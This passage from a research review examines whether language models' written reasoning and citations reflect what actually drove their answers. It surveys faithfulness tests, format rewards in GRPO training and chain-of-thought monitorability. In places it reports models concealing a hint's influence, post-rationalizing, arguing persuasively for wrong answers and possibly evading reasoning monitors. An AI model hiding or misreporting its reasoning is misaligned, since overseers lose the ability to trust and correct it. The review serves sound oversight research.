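Qwen's answers changed substantially more often than Llama's, which suggests that Qwen, the reasoning model, relied more on what it had written. One reasoning model and two datasets are weak evidence for a general difference, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models generally more faithful than others, using ordinary prompts with no planted hint. The reasoning models still sometimes justified answers without disclosing a systematic bias.

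### When the model would have known the answer anyway

A model can give the same answer after its written reasoning is corrupted because it can solve the problem without that reasoning. For example, a model that can add 264 and 964 without writing anything down will probably answer 1,228 even if someone corrupts its working. The original working may still have correctly described how the model adds. Lanham and colleagues accept this possibility. Parcalabescu and Frank go further, arguing that the tests rely on the assumption that the model needs its reasoning, although reasoning improved accuracy only slightly on most of the original tasks.

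Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined a shortcut that Lanham and colleagues had used to compare models of different sizes. The shortcut measures how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and treats a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham and colleagues found a similar pattern in other families of models, but noticed that weak models often favor a particular letter, such as A, whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer twice out of habit. To correct for this, they shuffled the options and measured how often the model picked the same letter again:

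$$\text{normalized unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

With this correction, weak models no longer looked especially unfaithful. The corrected score also closely followed accuracy, which accounted for 74 percent of its variance, compared with 2.5 percent for the uncorrected score. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure is very informative about faithfulness.

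Some of that correlation probably comes from the formula itself. When the answer options are reordered, a model that knows the right answer picks its new letter, so the denominator falls toward chance as accuracy rises, which raises the score. Regardless of the correlation, an unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the text on that question, but it does not show whether the text was true. The tests are most informative on questions that a model usually gets wrong without reasoning.

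### Rewriting the rationale to support another answer

Deleting or corrupting a rationale can leave text unlike anything the model normally reads. An alternative is to turn it into an equally fluent argument for a different answer. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, adapted Madsen and colleagues' self-consistency check, in which a model edits its own input, so that the model edits its explanation:

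1. The model answers a question with its own explanation in front of it.
2. The experimenter asks it to change the explanation as little as possible so that it supports another answer.
3. In a fresh session, the model answers the original question with the edited explanation in front of it.
4. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. Otherwise it counts as unfaithful.

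For the tennis photograph, the model might change "a handle with strings above it" to "a handle with a canopy above it" and then answer "an umbrella".

Dhaini and colleagues tried this rewriting test on GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral 7B, using six datasets. They compared it with a composite score that averages a similar rewriting test with two other checks: whether the explanation can answer questions that the model generated from it, and whether the model recognizes that it lacks information once the key words are removed. The two methods disagreed on about half of the explanations. When they disagreed on grade-school math problems, the composite score nearly always passed the explanation and the rewriting test failed it. On questions about what caused an event, the reverse was usually true.

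The counts of disagreements also give lower bounds on how often explanations passed or failed the rewriting test. At least 63 percent of Mistral 7B's explanations failed it on the math problems, and at least 47 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's passed it on the causal questions.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Dhaini and colleagues decided which composite scores counted as faithful. They meant to label the top quarter of scores in each dataset as faithful, but on the math problems at least 48 percent of explanations received that label, presumably because many tied at the cutoff. A different cutoff would have changed how often the methods disagreed, but the methods still wouldn't be interchangeable because they check different things.

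A more basic limitation is that the rewriting test does not show what led the model to its first answer. The original explanation came after that answer, so it could not have caused it. A pass shows only that an explanation can sway the model when someone places it in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to consider the paragraph and answer the question, so a model that follows instructions and reads well may adopt whatever the paragraph concludes.

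### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the rationale

Parcalabescu and Frank developed a measure, CC-SHAP, that doesn't alter the rationale. It estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the rationale, then compares the two. The idea is that if "net" and "court" contributed most to the answer but "hand" contributed most to the explanation, the explanation probably came from a different process than the answer did.

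The contributions are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the players are input tokens and the payout is the probability of an output token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model with different parts of the input masked. For each input token j and output token t, average the difference that adding j makes to the probability of t. This average is the Shapley value φ, which is negative if j makes t less likely.
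2. Put the values for each output token on a common scale by dividing by the sum of their absolute sizes:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

3. Average these ratios over the tokens of the answer to get a contribution a_j for each input token, and over the tokens of the rationale to get e_j.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

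The score is 1 if the input tokens contribute in the same proportions to the answer and the rationale, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose an input has three parts that contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer. The score is 0.98 if they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the rationale, and 0.46 if they contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Trying every combination of masked tokens would take too long, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample, which still takes about four minutes per example.

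They applied CC-SHAP to 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples of each. Scores on e-SNLI, the dataset of paired sentences, were all close to zero, from −0.11 to 0.18. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the base versions, which had no training as assistants. For example, when Mistral 7B explained its answers afterwards, the base version scored −0.08 and the chat version 0.18. Model size made no clear difference to the scores.

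Unlike tests based on edits, CC-SHAP can detect a mismatch between how the inputs contribute to the answer and how they contribute to the rationale, even when the model's answers never change. But it doesn't take the rationale's meaning into account. If the court was the main influence on both the answer "a tennis racket" and the sentence about a handle and strings, the score could be high even though the sentence names the wrong evidence. Parcalabescu and Frank consider similar contributions necessary for faithfulness but do not claim that they are sufficient.

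### Images count for more in explanations than in answers

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to four vision-language models with 7 billion parameters each. They divided each picture into patches, usually 36, and treated each patch as an input token. This let them compute CC-SHAP as before, and also the share of the total contribution that came from the picture:

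$$\text{image share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{patches}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{patches}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{words}} |\phi_j|}$$

Text contributed more than the image for every model and task. The image contributed significantly more when the models wrote explanations than when they gave answers, and this difference was larger for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written after it. Most of the models were less self-consistent than text-only models.

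The dominance of text is not very surprising, because the text includes the question, which a model needs in order to answer. The difference between answers and explanations is more informative, because a model may refer to the picture in detail when it explains an answer that it based mostly on the wording of the question. Someone who judged by the explanation would overestimate how much the answer depended on the picture. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

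### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but so can an unfaithful one, such as their example of a "sleeper agent", which has hidden harmful behavior but whose outputs look consistent on the surface. The reverse can happen too, since a model could contradict itself even though the same parameters produced both its answer and its explanation. Looking inside the model would not immediately show whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody has established how far the computations behind the answer and the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

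To support the argument, they ran the earlier tests on the same models and data. The share of Llama 2 7B's rationales on e-SNLI that passed ranged from 1 percent to 65 percent, depending on the test. The results for GPT-2, a much weaker model, show how such gaps arise. Its answers on e-SNLI practically never changed, whatever the experimenters did. An unchanged answer fails the early answering, added mistakes and filler tests but passes the paraphrasing and hints tests, so GPT-2 scored 0 percent on the first three and 100 percent on the other two.

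These interventions establish causal dependence, which is more than agreement between outputs. When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning becomes part of the input it uses to compute the answer. If the experimenter changes only the reasoning and the answer changes, the answer depended on the reasoning, whichever parameters were involved.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measured this dependence by causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect of a hint into two routes. Let x be the question, x_h the question with a hint, and c and c_h the reasoning that the model writes in each case. Let p be the probability of the answer that the hint favors. Then

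$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

averaged over the questions. For the indirect effect, the experimenter removes the hint from the question but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. Suppose the favored answer has a probability of 10 percent without the hint. If adding the hint to the question and keeping the old reasoning raises it to 25 percent, the direct effect is 15 points. If the new reasoning alone raises it to 40 percent, the indirect effect is 30 points.

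When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models tested, on every dataset, and was sometimes larger than the direct effect. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer and didn't just justify one already settled, even though it never mentioned the professor. But when the hint was in a metadata tag, Qwen3-32B's indirect effect was negative, meaning the reasoning it wrote after seeing the tag made the hinted answer less likely.

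The same paper also trained models to forget one step of their reasoning, then asked the question again without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model's knowledge corresponding to that step was helping to produce the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the rationales that had failed the hint test and to which this method could apply contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, with weaker results here and stronger ones on the filler test. The method partly meets the demand to look beyond outputs, but it works only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning.

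The reply works for causal faithfulness, but it does not establish explanatory faithfulness, the other sense that Siegel and colleagues distinguish. In the mediation experiment, the reader sees an argument that influenced the answer but learns nothing about the professor's remark that led the model to make that argument. The reply does not apply to explanations written after the answer, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection still holds for them.

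### Faithful without naming the hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also tested its claim that a rationale can be faithful without naming the hint. If such a rationale is only incomplete, a model that leaves out the hint in one attempt might include it in another. For each question, the experimenters collected n rationales from runs in which the hint had changed the answer. If c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen rationales mentions it is

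$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's opinion, this figure reached nearly 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50 percent for the other two small models. With black squares or metadata, further attempts made little difference for any of the three.

The 90 percent figure could arise even if each rationale rarely mentioned the professor. With a 13 percent chance of a mention per rationale, 16 independent attempts would produce at least one mention 89 percent of the time. A user normally sees only one rationale, which would usually omit the hint. The experiment does show that Gemma can report the influence, but the flat results for the other two hints suggest that some influences rarely appear in rationales, however many are generated.

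The measurement is also uncertain, because the model that judged whether a rationale mentioned the hint missed about two-thirds of the mentions people had found. But the filler and forgetting results held up when the experimenters kept only rationales that contained none of the hint's words. The evidence supports only the limited claim that a rationale's failure to name a hint does not prove that the stated reasoning had no effect on the answer.

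### Testing the tests

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed judging faithfulness tests by their diagnosticity, which is the probability that a test gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score. Random guessing would give a diagnosticity of 0.5.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created cases where the more faithful explanation is known. They edited a model's knowledge in two ways that lead to the same answer. One version was edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. For the first version, a good test should score this explanation higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer".

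They tried seven tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the diagnosticity, on two of the four tasks, of the five tests that apply to reasoning before the answer.

| Test | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
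| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

No test scored reliably above 0.5 across both models and all four tasks. Paraphrasing came closest, significantly outperforming guessing in five of eight comparisons. On the task that required several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than guessing. Using larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the results.

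The edits did not always work, which weakens some of these results. Zaman and Srivastava checked them by measuring whether the edited model predicted the matching explanation better than the other one. It did so less than half the time on a task about analogies between cities and countries, so poor scores there may reflect failed edits. The edits nearly always succeeded on fact-checking, yet the filler test favored the faithful explanation for Qwen and the unfaithful one for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that cut-off or meaningless text disrupts models, in which case a changed answer is weak evidence about the original reasoning.

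The counterfactual test from the previous section scored exactly zero on every task, mostly because of how it is scored. Each explanation can only pass or fail, so two explanations often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. For the same reason, the filler test's score on fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.82 to 0.01 when the test was made pass-or-fail. Tests that measure how much the answer's probability changes can distinguish explanations that a pass-or-fail test scores the same.

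Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked faithfulness tests against human annotations, using a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of faithful from unfaithful reasoning. When the model's answer was correct, the tests scored between 0.63 and 0.67. When it was wrong, none did detectably better than guessing, although 69 percent of the reasoning that annotators had marked as unfaithful led to wrong answers. Across all answers, predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70, matching or beating every test. Another language model, prompted to judge the reasoning, scored highest at 0.78.

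Human annotations are a weaker standard than edited models, for the reasons that Jacovi and Goldberg gave. The judge's advantage may come partly from using the same text as the annotators and detecting the same flaws. Still, both studies find the tests unreliable despite using very different standards. A score on any one test is therefore only weak evidence of whether a particular rationale is faithful.

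The families of tests also differ in how much access to the model they require.

| Family of tests | What it changes | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words and hints | The question | Inputs and outputs | Whether the rationale mentions something that changed the answer |
| Early answering, mistakes, paraphrasing, filler | The reasoning before the answer | The ability to supply altered reasoning and have the model continue | Whether the answer depends on the reasoning |
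| Rewriting for another answer | A finished rationale | Inputs and outputs | Whether the model follows a rationale placed in its prompt |
| Causal mediation | The pairing of question and reasoning | Altered reasoning and answer probabilities | How much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning |
| CC-SHAP | Nothing in the rationale; it masks parts of the input | Output probabilities over many runs | Whether the same parts of the input drive the answer and the rationale |
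| Forgetting a step | The model's parameters | The full model | Whether knowledge matching that step helps produce the answer |

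## Why can a rationale earn the full format reward without being faithful?

A format reward depends only on the text of a single rollout, while nearly all the tests in the previous two sections run a model more than once and change something between runs. Suppose two copies of a model see the photograph of the man on the tennis court. Both write, between the correct tags, that his hand grips a handle with strings above it, and both answer "a tennis racket". The first copy relied on the hand and the second on the court, so only the first rationale is faithful. Because their texts are identical, both earn the full format reward and the same answer reward.

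The same point holds for the quantity that training tries to increase. Let x be a question, y the text of a rollout, r(x, y) the reward, and π_θ(y | x) the probability that a model with parameters θ writes y. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Faithfulness depends on the computation that produced the text, which this formula does not take into account. Two models that write the same texts with the same probabilities have the same expected reward, even if only one model's explanations are faithful.

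Training can still affect faithfulness through the answer reward and the choice of questions, although no part of the reward measures faithfulness. Two models that work differently inside will usually write different things about some question. If the training set also included an image of a man holding an umbrella on a tennis court, the copy that relied on the court would tend to answer wrongly and lose the answer reward.

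### Four rollouts

Suppose the answer and the format each carry half the weight, as in Kancheti and colleagues' baseline:

$$r = 0.5\, r_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{format}}$$

The model produces four rollouts for the tennis photograph. In the first two, the court led it to the answer.

| Rollout | Answer score | Format score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags present, names the court, answers "a tennis racket" (faithful) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1 |
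| Tags present, names the hand, answers "a tennis racket" (unfaithful) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1 |
| No tags, answers "a tennis racket" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Tags present, answers "a ball" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which gives the advantages in the last column. GRPO reinforces the faithful and the unfaithful rationale equally.

The format term, whatever its weight, cancels once every rollout has the tags, as it does with DeepSeek-R1's reward. If three of the four rollouts are then correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the advantages are about 0.58 for each correct rollout and −1.73 for the wrong one. Scoring only the answers, as 1, 1, 1 and 0, gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halved weight on the answer.

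From then on, the share of faithful rationales can change only if one kind of rationale leads to correct answers more often than the other. Suppose the man's hand is often blurred, so rollouts that rely on it are right 80 percent of the time, while rollouts that rely on the setting but mention the hand are right 90 percent of the time. The second kind earns more reward on average, so training makes unfaithful rationales more common. If the setting predicted the answer less accurately than the hand, the same reward would make them rarer.

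### When the answer reward favors reasoning that the model uses

The best reply to this argument is that a model can solve some questions only by working through them. Suppose a model cannot multiply two six-digit numbers without writing down the partial products. If it writes them and then ignores them, its answer will almost always be wrong. In nearly all the rollouts that earn the answer reward, the model used the written steps, so training strengthens its dependence on them. The format reward helps a little, because the tags prompt the model to write something before it answers.

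*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites evidence from Emmons and colleagues (2025) that tasks requiring real multi-step computation increase monitorability. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing and why.

The reply holds only if the model needs the written steps, which depends on the model as much as on the question. The model must also have no easier route to the right answer, such as a hint or a background that gives the answer away. Multiple-choice options weaken the effect too, because a guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time. Finally, the model must succeed on some attempts and fail on others, since it learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical rewards.

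The tennis question fails the second condition, because a model can infer the answer from the court. Many everyday questions probably fail the first condition, like the school science questions in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, where reasoning rarely changed the answer.

Even when all the conditions hold, the rationale is only causally faithful. It may still omit what led the model to reason as it did, such as the professor's opinion in the mediation experiment.

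### Meeting the form without the content

Some developers have added rules to their format checks to stop models from satisfying them with empty or trivial reasoning. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, trained two models to reason in Cantonese with this reward:

$$R = m \cdot g \cdot (0.5\, r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{aux}})$$

Here m, between 0 and 1, measures whether the output is in the right language and script, and g is a format gate that is either 0 or 1. A rollout passes the gate only if it begins with exactly one non-empty block of reasoning and that block is not just a placeholder such as "none", "null", "empty" or "no reasoning". A rollout that fails scores zero even if its answer is correct.

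Cheng and colleagues added the list of placeholders because the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model had stopped reasoning at an earlier stage of training. When they sampled four outputs for each of 60,850 prompts, 64.5 percent of the outputs contained no reasoning. Before that stage, they had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the training examples so that the model could also answer without it. The model learned to open the reasoning block and close it immediately, an easy pattern to predict. In one case, it left the block empty and then worked through the problem correctly in its answer.

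Reinforcement learning had not yet begun, so the model had not learned to write these empty blocks by being rewarded for them. But a check for the tags alone would have given the blocks full marks, and GRPO would then have reinforced them whenever the answer was correct.

Even with the gate, much of the reward depends on surface features of the text. The auxiliary score, r_aux, averages three measures: signs of step-by-step reasoning, the length of the response and the length of the reasoning. Together they make up half of the score before the language multiplier, and none of them depends on whether the reasoning is true or whether the model used it.

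Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, used a simpler rule in polyGRPO, a system that trains models on math problems with reasoning in several languages. It gives one point for a correct answer and one for the required format, which includes at least 100 characters of reasoning. They added the minimum to stop the model from writing almost nothing before its answer. But "I will now think carefully about this problem, step by step, before I give the final answer to the user" would meet the minimum without containing any reasoning.

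The format reward did improve the reasoning text in other ways. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the model often skipped steps, repeated itself or added irrelevant text, especially at the smallest size and in languages with little training data, such as Thai and Swahili. Rules like these can prevent particular failures, but they check only properties of the text, so a rationale can still satisfy all of them without being faithful.

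### Training on the format reward alone

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, became much worse at math when a format check was its only reward. In a small 2026 test, the model had to put its final answers to grade-school problems inside a pair of tags. Over 100 steps of GRPO, the share of outputs that did so rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. By step 20, compliance had already reached 0.967 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060, so most of the drop in accuracy came while the format reward still differed between rollouts.

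Combining the rewards avoided the collapse. With a weight of 0.7 on the answer and 0.3 on the format, compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy to 0.335 but lowered compliance to 0.062. Each result comes from a single run with 50 test questions, so small differences mean little, but the collapse under the format reward is too large to be noise from the choice of test questions.

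Larger models do not always lose accuracy. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) trained two vision-language models on 2,000 physics problems with pictures. Their format reward gave a quarter of a point for each of four pairs of tags, which marked the reasoning, the answer, its unit and the physical principle. They trained each version three times and tested it on other problems from the same dataset, PhyX, and on physics questions from the MMMU and SciBench benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of answers that another model judged correct.

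| Model and reward | PhyX | MMMU physics | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, untrained | 4.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, format only | 7.1 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, format and answer | 18.3 | 25.5 | 21.3 |
| Molmo 2 7B, untrained | 5.7 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Molmo 2 7B, format only | 4.5 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Molmo 2 7B, format and answer | 8.5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

With the format reward alone, Gemma 4 improved on all three tests, while Molmo 2 got worse on two and much better on SciBench. Some of the gains may come from the scoring, because the judge marked what appeared inside the answer tags. A model that solved a problem but omitted the tags would presumably get no credit, so learning to use them could raise its score without improving its physics. The answer reward produced much larger gains on most of the tests.

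Format rewards can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model and the test. Neither set of experiments tested faithfulness, and higher accuracy would not establish it. A model might learn to put a correct answer in the right place and still write a rationale unrelated to how it found that answer.

### When better explanations look like more faithful ones

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) claim in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* that training that included format rewards improved faithfulness. They compared GRPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They applied each method to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, then tested the models on 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math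 problems.

The GRPO models first learned the required tags from about 80 examples. They then generated four responses to each training question, and four reward functions scored each response. One checked whether the response followed the format exactly, and another gave partial credit for coming close. The other two rewarded a correct answer and consistent numerical reasoning.

Mohammadi and colleagues used two measures of faithfulness. The first used natural language inference (NLI), the task in e-SNLI, to check whether the model's reasoning implied the reference solution. For the second, a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, rated the reasoning for coherence and correctness. At 14 billion parameters, the results were:

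| Measure | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.755 | 0.740 |
| NLI score | 0.491 | 0.314 |
| Judge's rating | 0.748 | 0.576 |

The difference in accuracy is only three questions out of 200, but GRPO did much better on the other two measures. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO tends to produce reasoning that reflects the model's decision process more faithfully.

Neither measure can support that conclusion. Suppose a problem says that Sam buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away six, and the reference solution multiplies 3 by 12 and subtracts 6. A model that remembers the answer, 30, from its training data could write out this solution and score well on both measures without doing the calculation. Another model might count two full boxes and half of the third, and say so. Its rationale would be faithful but might not imply the reference solution. Both measures assess the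 quality of the written solution without changing the question or the reasoning to see what the answer depended on.

The NLI scores do not follow accuracy closely. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO model already had a higher NLI score than the DPO model (0.476 versus 0.313), although it answered fewer questions correctly. As the GRPO models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy tripled from 0.250 to 0.755, while the NLI score rose only from 0.476 to 0.491. The gap in NLI scores between the two methods may partly reflect how closely each model's explanations matched the style of the reference solutions.

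The comparison also changes too many things to isolate the effect of the format reward. GRPO trained for one pass on about 15 percent of the GSM8K training questions, while DPO trained for three passes on a separate set of 1,200 preference pairs. DPO also used no format reward, answer reward or reward for numerical consistency. The training was unstable as well. At 3 billion parameters, the GRPO model's accuracy was only 0.055, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to using the same training settings for every model size.

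To isolate the effect of the format reward, a researcher would need to run GRPO twice on the same questions, once with the format terms and once without, and then apply intervention tests to both models.

### Does training for correct answers make models disclose more?

Xiong and colleagues did use interventions. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Both models had already learned to write long reasoning. At intervals during training, the researchers planted hints in test questions and had another model, the monitor, read the reasoning for signs of the hint's influence. They scored the results as

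$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of influenced cases that the monitor detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced cases that it clears. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that detects 80 percent of influenced cases and clears 75 percent of uninfluenced ones scores 0.60. A monitor that guessed at random would score at most 0.25. A model cannot score well just by mentioning every hint, because a monitor that flagged every case would have a specificity of zero.

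Earlier work suggested that monitorability improves at first under this kind of training. Xiong and colleagues attribute this observation to Chen and colleagues (2025), whose hints *Lie to Me* adapted, and to the 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. Both studies found that the improvement often leveled off or reversed as training continued. Chen and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hints in metadata. Mohammadi and colleagues recount that wrong hints could lead such models to abandon a correct answer and argue persuasively for the wrong one.

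Xiong and colleagues found the same early improvement, but its size depended on the training questions. The table gives the change in score, averaged over both models. The first column compares the best result in the first 300 steps with the untrained model, and the second shows any further gain over that best result.

| Training questions | First 300 steps | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
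| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Math | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of several noisy measurements favors lucky ones. They were also not universal, since training Qwen3-4B on science questions lowered its score slightly on science and considerably on code. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with disclosure, and the direction of the correlation varied by model and subject.

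Instruction-following tasks gave the largest early gain, although they reward a model for obeying constraints in the prompt and not for explaining itself. Training on the other subjects for 600 steps and then on these tasks for another 600 produced the highest peak scores, 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model. These results don't necessarily favor format rewards, even though those also check whether a model obeys constraints. A format reward usually demands the same tags every time, so a model can learn to produce them without reading the prompt closely. Instructions that vary from one prompt to the next require the model to pay attention to them, and the hints are in the prompt too.

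The models' attention patterns fit this explanation. Attention weights show how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes the next token. Versions with higher scores attended more to the prompt, both when reasoning and when answering, and tended to attend less to their reasoning when answering. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, in which the reasoning mentions the hint but does not produce the answer.

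They checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, versions with higher hint scores also tended to follow the altered conclusion more often on most tasks. For the smaller model, the relationship varied by subject. This test provides better evidence than the attention weights, which do not show what the model used, and it suggests that Qwen3-4B's disclosure and its reliance on reasoning were correlated. The test does not show that the format reward caused either, because every run used the same combination of answer and format rewards.

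Another possible cause is that training made the outputs less varied. Versions whose next tokens were more predictable usually scored higher. For the smaller model on medical questions, the correlation between unpredictability and score was about −0.82. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model may have settled on a few patterns of reasoning that happen to be easier to monitor.

### Hard questions and long reasoning

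Xiong and colleagues tested whether harder training problems make reasoning more revealing, as the reply about questions that require working through might suggest. They sorted math problems by how many of 16 attempts succeeded. After 400 steps of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with a mixture and 0.21 with hard ones. On math questions alone, the scores were 0.45, 0.41 and 0.06. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model solved too few of the hard problems for the reward to strengthen any consistent way of reasoning.

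Hard questions also lowered the scores at test time. Both models disclosed less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on easier science questions, and their scores fell as logic puzzles grew larger. Xiong and colleagues suggest that when a model cannot derive an answer, it may rely on the hint without saying so.

These results are compatible with Emmons and colleagues' finding. A model may be more likely to use its reasoning on a problem if it needs to write out the steps and can often complete them. If the problem is too hard, the steps do not lead to an answer, and using a hint or guessing becomes easier.

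Raising the limit on reasoning length during training did not help either. The average score fell from 0.36 at 4,096 tokens to 0.29 at 8,192, even though accuracy improved slightly. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but it compared lengths when models were answering questions, not limits during training. A reward for length, like the one in CantoneseLLM v2, may therefore produce more text without making the reasoning more revealing.

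### How other stages of training affect what reasoning reveals

The answer also depends on how much a model can do without written reasoning, which reinforcement learning only partly determines. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how much it can control what its written reasoning contains, called controllability.

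The first measure improved with some changes in architecture and when the base model, before any later training, was better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second measure, controllability. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion about the first measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. The evidence in the post indicates that lower perplexity consistently goes with a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The set of questions that force a model to write out its working therefore shrinks as base models improve.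 A training problem that made one model rely on its reasoning may not have the same effect on its successor, even with an identical reward.

The evidence on how well models can control their reasoning is less consistent. In earlier experiments, OpenAI found that this control increased with model size but fell quickly with more post-training, the training that follows the base model. The later study found that reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, can increase it. Greater control does not necessarily mean that a model will hide anything. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, the later study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some of its tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

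## Does a model that must cite its sources cite the ones it used?

In text, the usual evidence marker is a citation number, which a program can check for as easily as it checks for tags. Citations are especially common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. A reader who sees "[2]" after a sentence may assume both that passage 2 supports the sentence and that the model used the passage to write it.

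Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate these assumptions. They call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a passage that says it is Berlin. The model might take the answer from the passage and cite it. It might instead answer from what it learned in training, then cite the passage because it agrees. The output is the same either way, but the citation is faithful only in the first case. They call the second process post-rationalization. If the model chose a passage just because it contained the word "Berlin", it could even cite one about the city's nightlife, and the citation would also be incorrect.

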